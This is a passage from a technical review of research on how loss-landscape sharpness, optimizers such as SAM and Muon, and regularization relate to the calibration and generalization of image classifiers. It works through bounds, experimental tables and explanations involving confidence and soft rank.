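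SAM kept sharpness lower than gradient descent and SGD did, but its training ECE peaked about as high and took longer to fall. With Muon and BulkSGD, training ECE peaked much lower and fell faster. Morosini and colleagues conclude that damping steps in steep directions matters more for calibration on the training set than reaching a flat minimum. In the conference abstract, they call the comparison a causal test.

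The BulkSGD result is good evidence against a simple effect of flatness on calibration. With the top one, three or five directions removed, sharpness rose into the thousands, far above the values for the other optimizers, while training ECE stayed comparatively low. If high curvature by itself caused miscalibration, these networks should have been the worst calibrated.

It is weaker evidence for the second idea, because these optimizers change more than the size of steps in steep directions. *BSFA* (2025) scaled only the steps outside the steep directions, and this markedly changed how fast the training loss fell. Muon amplifies weak components of the update, so it may fit the training images sooner. Since training ECE goes to zero once a network fits all its images with high confidence, faster fitting would also make ECE fall faster. Comparing the optimizers at equal training accuracy, rather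 than over time, would help separate the two explanations.

### A bound on both quantities

Morosini and colleagues explain the correlation by a quantity that limits both calibration error and curvature. Let $m$ be the margin of an image, and let $Q$ be the average of $e^{-m}$ over all images. Images with large margins add almost nothing to $Q$, and misclassified ones, whose margins are negative, add more than 1 each. With $K$ classes, they prove that

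$$\text{ECE} \le (K-1)\,Q, \qquad \lambda_{\max} \le 2C^2(K-1)\,Q$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the top eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix and $C$ is the most by which any image's logits can magnify a small shift in the weights. (The main theorem uses a robust margin, the smallest margin within a small distance of the image. It can only be smaller than the ordinary margin, so it makes the bounds looser.)

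The proof for ECE takes three steps:

- ECE is at most the average gap between an image's confidence and its outcome, counted as 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, because gaps within a bin can only cancel.
- That gap is at most $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. For a correct prediction the two are equal. For a wrong one the gap is the confidence itself, which is part of the probability that the true class didn't get.
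- Each wrong class has at most $e^{-m}$ times the probability of the true class, so $1 - p_y$ is at most $(K-1)e^{-m}$.

The curvature matrix $\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ has a top eigenvalue of at most $2(1 - p_y)$, and mapping the matrix to weight space multiplies that eigenvalue by at most $C^2$.

The bounds are correct but usually very loose. Suppose a network with ten classes has a margin of −1 on 10% of its images and 5 on the rest. Then

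$$Q = 0.1\,e^{1} + 0.9\,e^{-5} \approx 0.278$$

and the bound on ECE is about 2.5. ECE can never exceed 1, so the bound says nothing. If only two classes have any real chance on each image, the actual ECE is about 0.08.

Every misclassified image adds at least 1 to the sum behind $Q$, so $Q$ is at least the error rate. With ten classes, the bound on ECE exceeds 1 whenever more than one image in nine is misclassified. The bound is therefore uninformative for every ResNet-20 that Morosini and colleagues tested, since none had a test accuracy above 86.2%.

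The theory is stronger once the network classifies every training image correctly. Every bin then has an accuracy of 100%, so training ECE is just one minus the average confidence, and

$$\frac{Q}{K} \le \text{ECE} \le (K-1)\,Q$$

With ten classes, the upper limit is still 90 times the lower one. Curvature has only an upper limit, which implies that ECE is at least $\lambda_{\max}/(2C^2K(K-1))$. Suppose $C^2$ is 200, about what the last layer of the small network contributes if all its activations are close to 1 or −1. A sharpness of 200 then implies an ECE of at least about 0.006. Low sharpness does not imply either a low or a high ECE.

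A shared upper bound doesn't show that one quantity drives the other, or even that the two rise and fall together. The bounds do make it unsurprising that both quantities end near zero on the training set, since curvature in the logits vanishes at high confidence. But Morosini and colleagues describe the strong correlation well before that point as surprising, and the bounds explain little of it.

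### Why training and test calibration part

Some test images keep negative margins, which become more negative as the logits grow. The network is so confident about a test image with a margin of −5 that the image adds almost nothing to the curvature, but it adds 148 to the sum behind $Q$. Curvature depends on the margin between the two highest logits, regardless of which class is correct, while calibration depends on whether the top class is the true one. The two kinds of margin are the same on a perfectly fitted training set but can move in opposite directions on new images.

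Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, describe the same split without curvature. Test ECE is at most training ECE plus the difference between the two, and they make two empirical claims about these parts:

- Networks trained with cross-entropy are close to calibrated on their own training images.
- The difference between test and training ECE is no larger than the difference between test and training error.

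Carrell and colleagues' main example is a small Vision Transformer that learned to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 artificial images resembling CIFAR-10. Early on, training and test ECE were both below 0.05, although the test error was still above 20%. As the network later fitted its training images, training ECE went to zero and test ECE rose almost to the test error. This is the expected end point, because a network with a confidence of 1 in every prediction has an ECE equal to its error rate. A network that saw fresh images throughout had no such gap between training and test ECE, and its ECE stayed low even while its error was high. The second claim held for six families of networks, but Carrell and colleagues don't present either claim as universal.

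The first claim seems to conflict with the peak in training ECE that Morosini and colleagues found. Both can be right if the peak is low, since Carrell and colleagues admit that they can't yet say how close to zero is close enough. There is also reason to expect low training ECE most of the time, because the network can rescale its logits by adjusting its last layer whenever that would lower the training loss. Training therefore tends to remove general over- or underconfidence on the training images, though large swings at the edge of stability might interrupt this.

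Berta and colleagues describe a model in which a classifier's confidence can change without affecting its error rate. In a two-class problem where the features of each class follow a normal distribution, a linear classifier has an expertise level $a$, which depends only on the direction of its weights, and a confidence level $c$, which is their length on a suitable scale. Its error rate is $\Phi(-a/2)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. It is calibrated exactly when $c = a$. With $a = 2$, the error rate is 15.9%. If training doubles the weights of a calibrated classifier, so that $c = 4$, the error rate stays at 15.9% but the classifier becomes overconfident. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 fully restores calibration.

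Nothing in training keeps $c$ equal to $a$ on new data. Once the training set is well separated, $c$ can keep growing while $a$ still improves slowly. Stopping at the lowest validation loss then gives a network that is already overconfident but hasn't learned all it could. Berta and colleagues suggest fitting a temperature after every epoch and keeping the network from the epoch with the lowest validation loss after scaling.

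They tested this rule over ten runs per network and applied temperature scaling at the end of each run. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the rule reduced test NLL from 1.015 to 0.983 and ECE from 0.019 to 0.016, with almost the same accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it reduced NLL from 0.161 to 0.154 and raised accuracy from 94.6% to 95.1%. On SVHN, it made no clear difference.

### A loss that targets the margin

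Morosini and colleagues use their bound to design a training loss, CalMO, which adds two penalties to cross-entropy:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_r\,D\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,p(x_{\text{adv}})\bigr) + \lambda_s\,\|\nabla_x m\|^2$$

The first penalty compares the probabilities for a picture $x$ with those for $x_{\text{adv}}$, a copy altered slightly to raise the loss. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The second penalty is large when small changes to the pixels would change the margin a lot. The experiments used $\lambda_r = 0.5$ and $\lambda_s = 0.01$, without tuning.

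The reasoning is that a network can have huge margins at its training images but much smaller ones right beside them. If margins are also large nearby, test images close to a training image should have large margins too. But the alterations may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and in practice by at most 6/255, because the procedure takes three steps of 2/255 from the original image. Two different photographs of cats differ by far more than that, so any benefit on test images must come from a broader change in the network.

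The second penalty, which the paper calls a flatness term, concerns changes to the pixels, not the weights. The paper doesn't measure sharpness in the CalMO networks, so its results can't show whether flatter minima improve calibration.

The test used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training steps and three runs per setting. Morosini and colleagues took the test results from the step with the best validation loss:

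| Optimizer | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, CalMO | Training ECE, plain | Training ECE, CalMO | Test ECE, plain | Test ECE, CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% | 80.1% | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.081 | 0.056 |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 83.2% | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.045 |
| Muon | 80.3% | 81.7% | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.065 | 0.019 |
| SAM | 85.0% | 85.2% | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

CalMO lowered the average test ECE with all four optimizers without reducing accuracy. The improvement was large with Muon, well beyond the variation between runs, but with SAM it was within that variation. CalMO also raised training ECE in all four cases. Because these networks classify practically all their training images correctly, the higher training ECE only means that they are slightly less certain about those images, which accompanied better calibration on new ones.

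The next table gives the test ECE for each penalty alone and for two older methods, label smoothing and focal loss:

| Optimizer | Altered copies only | Pixel sensitivity only | Both (CalMO) | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.062 | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.082 | 0.029 |
| AdamW | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.059 | 0.042 |
| Muon | 0.052 | 0.046 | 0.019 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| SAM | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.067 | 0.089 |

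The combination clearly beat both of its parts only with Muon. With SGD, focal loss had a lower ECE than CalMO, and with AdamW the two were about the same. SAM already gave a low ECE, and adding either label smoothing or focal loss made calibration much worse, probably because they left the network underconfident.

The baselines are weak. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 that was more accurate than any of these networks and, after temperature scaling, better calibrated. Morosini and colleagues set out to show that training alone can improve calibration and didn't compare CalMO with temperature scaling, which would take far less computation than making altered copies of every picture at every step.

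### SAM on training and test images

Morosini and colleagues found that SAM does little for calibration, but they compared the optimizers' ECE on training images. Tan and colleagues measured ECE on new images and report that SAM reduced it on several image sets, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

The ResNet-20 results on new images support Tan and colleagues. With plain cross-entropy, SAM had a test ECE of 0.020, less than a third of any other optimizer's. Muon, which did very well on the small network's training images, had a test ECE of 0.065, no better than AdamW's. The optimizer with the lowest training ECE was not the best calibrated on new images.

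Low training ECE is a doubtful goal for a network that fits all its training images. For such a network, training ECE measures only how close the average confidence is to 1. The network can lower it by inflating its logits, which tends to make it overconfident on new images. Morosini and colleagues themselves trace Muon's poor test calibration to its unusually large training margins. SAM had the highest training ECE of the four optimizers (0.006) and the lowest test ECE.

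SAM's better calibration on test images may still have little to do with flatness. SAM also had the highest test accuracy, by more than four percentage points, and Carrell and colleagues would expect a network with a smaller gap between training and test error to be better calibrated, regardless of its loss curvature.

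## Sharper networks that are better calibrated

In the workshop paper *Explicit Regularisation, Sharpness and Calibration*, Mason-Williams, Ekholm and Huszar (2024) reported that the better calibrated of two similar networks was typically the sharper one. One would expect the opposite if flat minima made networks better calibrated. Mason-Williams and colleagues mostly found the same result in a larger study, first posted in 2025 and since revised.

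### Six ways of training from the same start

They trained a ResNet-18, a VGG-19 (an older convolutional design) and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also trained the two convolutional networks on TinyImageNet, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

Each network was trained for 100 epochs in six ways: with SAM at its default radius, with weight decay of 0.0005, with augmentation (random crops and flips of the images), with SAM and weight decay, with SAM and augmentation, and with none of these. The six did not include the usual combination of weight decay and augmentation.

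For each of ten random seeds, Mason-Williams and colleagues used the same starting weights and image order for all six runs, so they could compare the runs in pairs. They measured sharpness by the Fisher-Rao norm, relative flatness and the average change in loss under small random weight shifts, which they call SAM-sharpness. A higher value on any of these measures means a sharper minimum.

Each method was compared with plain training, using a paired test for greater sharpness and further tests for better accuracy and calibration. The tests are one-sided, so a negative result for sharpness doesn't show that a method made the networks flatter.

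### Results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10

The training accuracy below is the sum of the test accuracy and the reported gap between the two.

| Training | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | ECE | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative flatness | SAM-sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 100% | 0.186 | 0.032 | 35 | 0.000014 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 0.108 | 0.107 | 75 | 0.000058 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 0.077 | 3.94 | 2,903 | 0.19 |
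| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 0.014 | 5.57 | 4,971 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 0.174 | 0.065 | 60 | 0.000034 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 100% | 0.096 | 0.127 | 89 | 0.000087 |

Every method lowered the ECE and raised all three sharpness measures relative to the plain networks. For nearly every method and measure, the change was in the same direction in all ten pairs of runs.

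Most of the improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy. If the networks were overconfident at every confidence level, their average test confidence was their accuracy plus their ECE. That gives 0.906 for plain training and 0.922 for augmentation with SAM. Confidence therefore rose by only 1.6 percentage points, while accuracy rose by almost 19, which narrowed the gap between them.

### Exceptions to the pattern

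On CIFAR-100, weight decay cut the ResNet-18's ECE from 0.220 to 0.099. Accuracy fell slightly, from 53.0% to 52.1%, so the improvement must have come from lower confidence. The networks trained with weight decay were the best calibrated of the CIFAR-100 ResNets but far from the sharpest. Their relative flatness was 137, compared with 4,197 for those trained with augmentation and SAM, which had an ECE of 0.145.

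On TinyImageNet, SAM made the ResNet-18 flatter and better calibrated. The Fisher-Rao norm fell from 0.479 to 0.427 and the ECE from 0.257 to 0.223. SAM-sharpness also fell, but by no more than the uncertainty in the averages. Mason-Williams and colleagues say that SAM flattened the VGG-19 on these images too, but its average sharpness was slightly higher on both measures they could compute. Their one-sided tests failed to show an increase in sharpness, which does not establish that it decreased.

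The sharpness measures can also disagree. Adding SAM to augmentation on CIFAR-10 lowered SAM-sharpness from 0.19 to 0.13 but raised the other two measures. The figures in the table come from augmented images. When measured on the original images, SAM-sharpness also rose, from 0.016 to 0.020.

The direction of the relationship also depends on what varies. Mason-Williams and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with other batch sizes and learning rates:

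| Batch size and learning rate | Accuracy, plain | ECE, plain | Fisher-Rao norm, plain | ECE, augmentation and SAM | Fisher-Rao norm, augmentation and SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256, 0.001 | 72.0% | 0.186 | 0.032 | 0.014 | 5.57 |
| 128, 0.001 | 76.7% | 0.154 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 4.07 |
| 256, 0.01 | 83.8% | 0.109 | 0.015 | 0.037 | 1.17 |
| 128, 0.01 | 85.0% | 0.109 | 0.003 | 0.036 | 1.01 |

Within each row, the sharper network is better calibrated, but among the plain networks alone, the flatter ones tend to be better calibrated. A researcher who varied only the learning rate and batch size could therefore conclude that flatness helps calibration, while one who varied only the regularization could conclude that it hurts. Mason-Williams and colleagues warn that this is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups reverses the trend within them.

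### Sharpness as a sign of complexity

They interpret sharpness as reflecting how complex a function the network has learned. Augmentation, for example, makes each class more varied, so the network needs tighter decision boundaries (the borders between regions where it predicts different classes). In their view, these tighter boundaries lead to a sharper minimum.

They begin with textbook functions of two variables. Himmelblau's function has four minima, all with value zero, but the trace of the Hessian ranges from 108 at one to 204.5 at another. Equally good minima can therefore differ in sharpness. However, this Hessian is taken with respect to the function's inputs, not the weights of a network that learns it.

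In a classification experiment with points arranged in circles, some networks at sharper minima had memorized their training points, while others generalized well and had tight decision boundaries. Extreme sharpness tended to indicate memorization, while moderate sharpness was associated with tighter boundaries.

A small calculation shows why a tight boundary can raise curvature. Suppose a classifier separates two circles by comparing a point's distance $r$ from the centre with a threshold $b$, and its logit difference is $w(r-b)$. If both circles lie at a distance $g$ from the threshold, every point has margin $wg$, and the curvature of the loss in $b$ is

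$$p(1-p)\,w^2$$

where $p$ is the confidence. With $g = 0.5$ and $w = 8$, the margin is 4 and the curvature is 1.13. If the circles move closer, so that $g = 0.25$, the classifier needs $w = 16$ to keep the same margin, and the curvature rises fourfold to 4.5. The confidence and the loss are unchanged, so this increase really does come from the tighter boundary.

But if training ends before $w$ grows beyond 8, the margin is only 2 and the curvature rises sixfold to 6.7. This time the classifier is sharper because its predictions on the training points are less confident, and its loss rises from 0.018 to 0.127.

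### Training images the network has not fitted

The same ambiguity affects the image classifiers. The plain ResNet-18 fitted every CIFAR-10 training image, with an average training loss of about 0.0001, so the curvature of its loss with respect to the logits was almost zero. The network trained with augmentation and SAM still misclassified 2.3% of its training images. It gave the true class a probability below one half on each of those images, so the loss on each was at least 0.69. These errors alone bring its average training loss to at least 0.016, about 160 times that of the plain network.

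Lower confidence on the training images could therefore explain much of the difference in sharpness, as Granziol argued for weight decay. The augmented SAM network was about 170 times as sharp as the plain one by the Fisher-Rao norm and about 140 times as sharp by relative flatness.

The Fisher-Rao norm is especially sensitive to confidence. In a rectifier network with $D$ layers and no bias terms, raising every weight by 1% raises the logits by about $D$ percent. For a correctly classified two-class image with margin $m$, this changes the loss in proportion to $D(1-p)m$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. The factor $(1-p)m$ falls from 0.072 at a margin of 4 to 0.0011 at a margin of 9. The norm of such a network depends only on its depth and its outputs for the training images, so it mainly measures how uncertain the network is about those images. A ResNet-18 has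 batch normalization and some biases, so this analysis is only a rough guide to its norm.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also varied SAM's radius, and the results fit this explanation:

| Radius $\rho$ | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | ECE | Fisher-Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain) | 72.0% | 100% | 0.186 | 0.032 |
| 0.0025 | 73.3% | 100% | 0.176 | 0.023 |
| 0.05 | 79.4% | 100% | 0.108 | 0.107 |
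| 0.25 | 83.5% | 93.3% | 0.026 | 8.71 |
| 0.5 | 62.9% | 64.5% | 0.079 | 14.8 |

The network trained with the smallest radius was flatter and slightly better calibrated than the plain one. As the radius increased from 0.05 to 0.25, the norm rose about 80-fold and the network stopped fitting all its training images. At 0.5 the network was even sharper, but it was less accurate and less well calibrated than at 0.25.

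The Vision Transformer is a more extreme case. With augmentation on CIFAR-10, its ECE fell from 0.308 to 0.019 and its Fisher-Rao norm rose about 100-fold. But it fitted only 74% of its training images, so it had probably not reached a minimum.

With weight decay, or with SAM at its default radius, the ResNet-18 still fitted all its CIFAR-10 training images, and its Fisher-Rao norm rose two- to threefold. Either a modest drop in training confidence or a more complex function could cause these smaller increases, and training accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations.

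### Comparing networks at equal training loss

One way to separate the two explanations is to stop each run when its training loss first reaches the same value, such as 0.05, and measure sharpness there. If the regularized networks were no sharper than the plain ones at that point, lower training confidence would explain the original difference. If they were still sharper, their logits would probably be more sensitive to the weights, as the complexity explanation implies.

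However, the average loss is an imperfect control. A two-class network can reach a loss of 0.05 by giving the correct class a probability of 0.951 on every image, or by giving it a probability near 1 on 99% of the images and having a loss of 5 on each of the rest. The average of $p(1-p)$ is about 700 times larger in the first case. A careful comparison would match the distribution of confidence, or at least report the average of $p(1-p)$.

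Mason-Williams and colleagues did not run such a comparison for their image classifiers. They trained them all for the same number of epochs and plotted final sharpness against final training loss.

Small networks that learned the textbook functions under squared error were compared at the same training loss. At a loss of 300, networks learning the complicated Rosenbrock and Beale functions had a sharpness between 20 and 50, while those learning the simple Sphere function, $x^2 + y^2$, were among the flattest. But a network that outputs zero everywhere has a loss of about 93 on the Sphere function, so it is already below 300 without learning anything. The functions also differ greatly in scale. Sharpness still differed at losses of 10 and 1, where only the easier functions could be compared. Squared error doesn't involve confidence, however, so these results don't test the confidence explanation.

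Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced between 20% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained a plain ResNet-18 on them. All the networks fitted their labels perfectly, and the final training loss was only 9% higher with fully random labels than with the true ones. Relative flatness, which is higher for sharper minima, rose from 33.7 to 47.1, so the harder task produced a sharper minimum at nearly the same loss.

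That is an increase of 40%, whereas augmentation multiplied relative flatness by 84. Random labels may be a poor substitute for the complexity that augmentation adds, but the difference suggests that augmentation affects sharpness mostly by making the network fit the training images less well.

The Fisher-Rao norm rose much more in this experiment, from 0.031 to 283, but that increase is a misleading guide to the function's complexity. The measurement used the unaltered training set, presumably with its true labels, so a network that had learned random labels made confident mistakes on most of the images. Those mistakes produce large gradients however complex the function is. Relative flatness avoids this problem because the Hessian of the last layer doesn't depend on the labels.

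A network that has learned only random labels classifies about 10% of new images correctly, so it is badly calibrated unless its confidence is also about 10%. A sharper minimum therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Mason-Williams and colleagues accept that they have no formal definition of complexity and that the causal relationship between training method, learned function and sharpness is unresolved.

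*On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (2023) measures the learned function directly, using the norm of the network's Jacobian, which is how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the input. It reports that this norm tracked the generalization gap better than the sharpness of the loss did under every form of regularization tested. The comparison did not include calibration.

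### Why landscape plots can look flatter

Mason-Williams and colleagues also plotted the training loss around their networks, moving the weights along two random directions in 51 steps each. The SAM networks often had broader valleys in these plots than the plain networks, even when they were sharper by all three measures. The researchers attribute this mismatch to the plots, which show only two of millions of directions and will usually miss the few sharpest ones.

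Distance from the minimum is probably another reason. The plotting method scales each direction to the size of the network's filters, so the edge of the plot represents a very large change in the weights, whereas the sharpness measures describe the loss close to the minimum.

A confident network can be flatter near the minimum and steeper farther away. Suppose a shift of length $t$ changes an image's logit difference from $m$ to $m(1-2t)$, so that a shift of 1 fully reverses the answer:

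| Starting logit difference | Curvature at the minimum | Loss after a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.13 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 9.0 |

The more confident network is 28 times as flat at the minimum, but its loss at the edge of the plot is more than twice as high, so a plot would make it look sharper. Mason-Williams and colleagues prefer numerical measures to plots for good reason, but a network's confidence affects both.

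### When flatness predicts the gap in loss

In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron connect calibration and flatness in another way. They find that calibration is one of the conditions under which the Hessian can predict the generalization gap, here the difference between test and training loss.

Their argument starts from a result that Takeuchi published in 1976. Training on $n$ images finds weights that differ randomly from the ideal ones, which would minimize the expected loss on all possible images. Let $H$ be the Hessian at the ideal weights and $C$ the covariance of the gradients of individual images there. For large $n$, the covariance of the error in the weights is about $H^{-1}CH^{-1}/n$. This error raises the loss on new images by about $\text{trace}(CH^{-1})/(2n)$ on average. Training has also fitted the particular images it saw, which lowers the training loss by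 the same amount, so

$$\text{gap} \approx \frac{\text{trace}(CH^{-1})}{n}$$

If a network is calibrated, and its errors and confidence are unrelated to how its logits respond to the weights, $C$ and $H$ are equal. Each direction then adds $1/n$ to the gap, however sharp it is. The weights stray farther in a flat direction, but the same displacement raises the loss less there, and the two effects cancel.

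What matters is therefore the number of directions. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ holds the weights in place along directions where the curvature is much smaller than $\lambda$, so those directions hardly count. Adding up the rest gives the soft rank:

$$\text{rank}_\lambda(H) = \text{trace}\bigl(H(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\bigr) = \sum_i \frac{h_i}{h_i + \lambda}$$

where the $h_i$ are the eigenvalues of $H$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an eigenvalue of 1 counts as 0.99, one of 0.01 as 0.5 and one of 0.0001 as 0.01. A Hessian with a single eigenvalue of 100 has a soft rank of about 1, and one with a hundred eigenvalues of 1 has a soft rank of 99, although both have a trace of 100. With 5,000 training images, the expected gaps are 0.0002 and 0.02.

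Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron prove that under these conditions the soft rank divided by $n$ gives the expected gap for large $n$, up to an error that shrinks with $\lambda$. Their proof requires the network to be calibrated at the ideal weights, but they don't show that any strength of weight decay achieves this.

If the network isn't calibrated, the soft rank is multiplied by the ratio of the network's squared error to its uncertainty. For two classes, the uncertainty is proportional to the average of $p(1-p)$. In the earlier example of tripled logits, the calibrated classifier's confidence and test accuracy are both 0.88, and its ratio on test images is 1. Tripling the logits raises its confidence to 0.998 and the test ratio to about 48. On the training images, all of which it gets right, the ratio is only 0.0025. The factor by which the soft rank underestimates an overconfident network's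 gap therefore can't be determined from the training data.

Their experiments used three small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with the images reduced to 7 by 7 grey pixels so that they could compute full matrices. They compared how well several measures, computed from training data, ranked the networks by their generalization gap:

| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap | Pairs of networks in the right order |
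|---|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 | 92% |
| Trace | 0.28 | 64% |
| Top eigenvalue | 0.08 | 54% |

The soft rank did far better than the two usual measures, and it predicted the gap best among the better calibrated networks. But it had an advantage because its formula includes the strength of weight decay, which varied by a factor of ten million across the experiments and directly affects overfitting. The comparison doesn't include weight decay alone as a predictor, so it is unclear how much the Hessian added.

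*Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) supports using both the Hessian and the gradient covariance. It reports that Takeuchi's formula describes the generalization gap well in networks that behave almost like linear functions of their weights, and cites earlier evidence that neither matrix is enough by itself.

The soft rank can't make flatness a reliable guide to the plain networks that Mason-Williams and colleagues trained. Those networks were badly calibrated, so the missing factor could be large. They also had no weight decay, and as $\lambda$ goes to zero, the soft rank becomes the ordinary rank, which counts every direction with any curvature and no longer measures how flat the minimum is.
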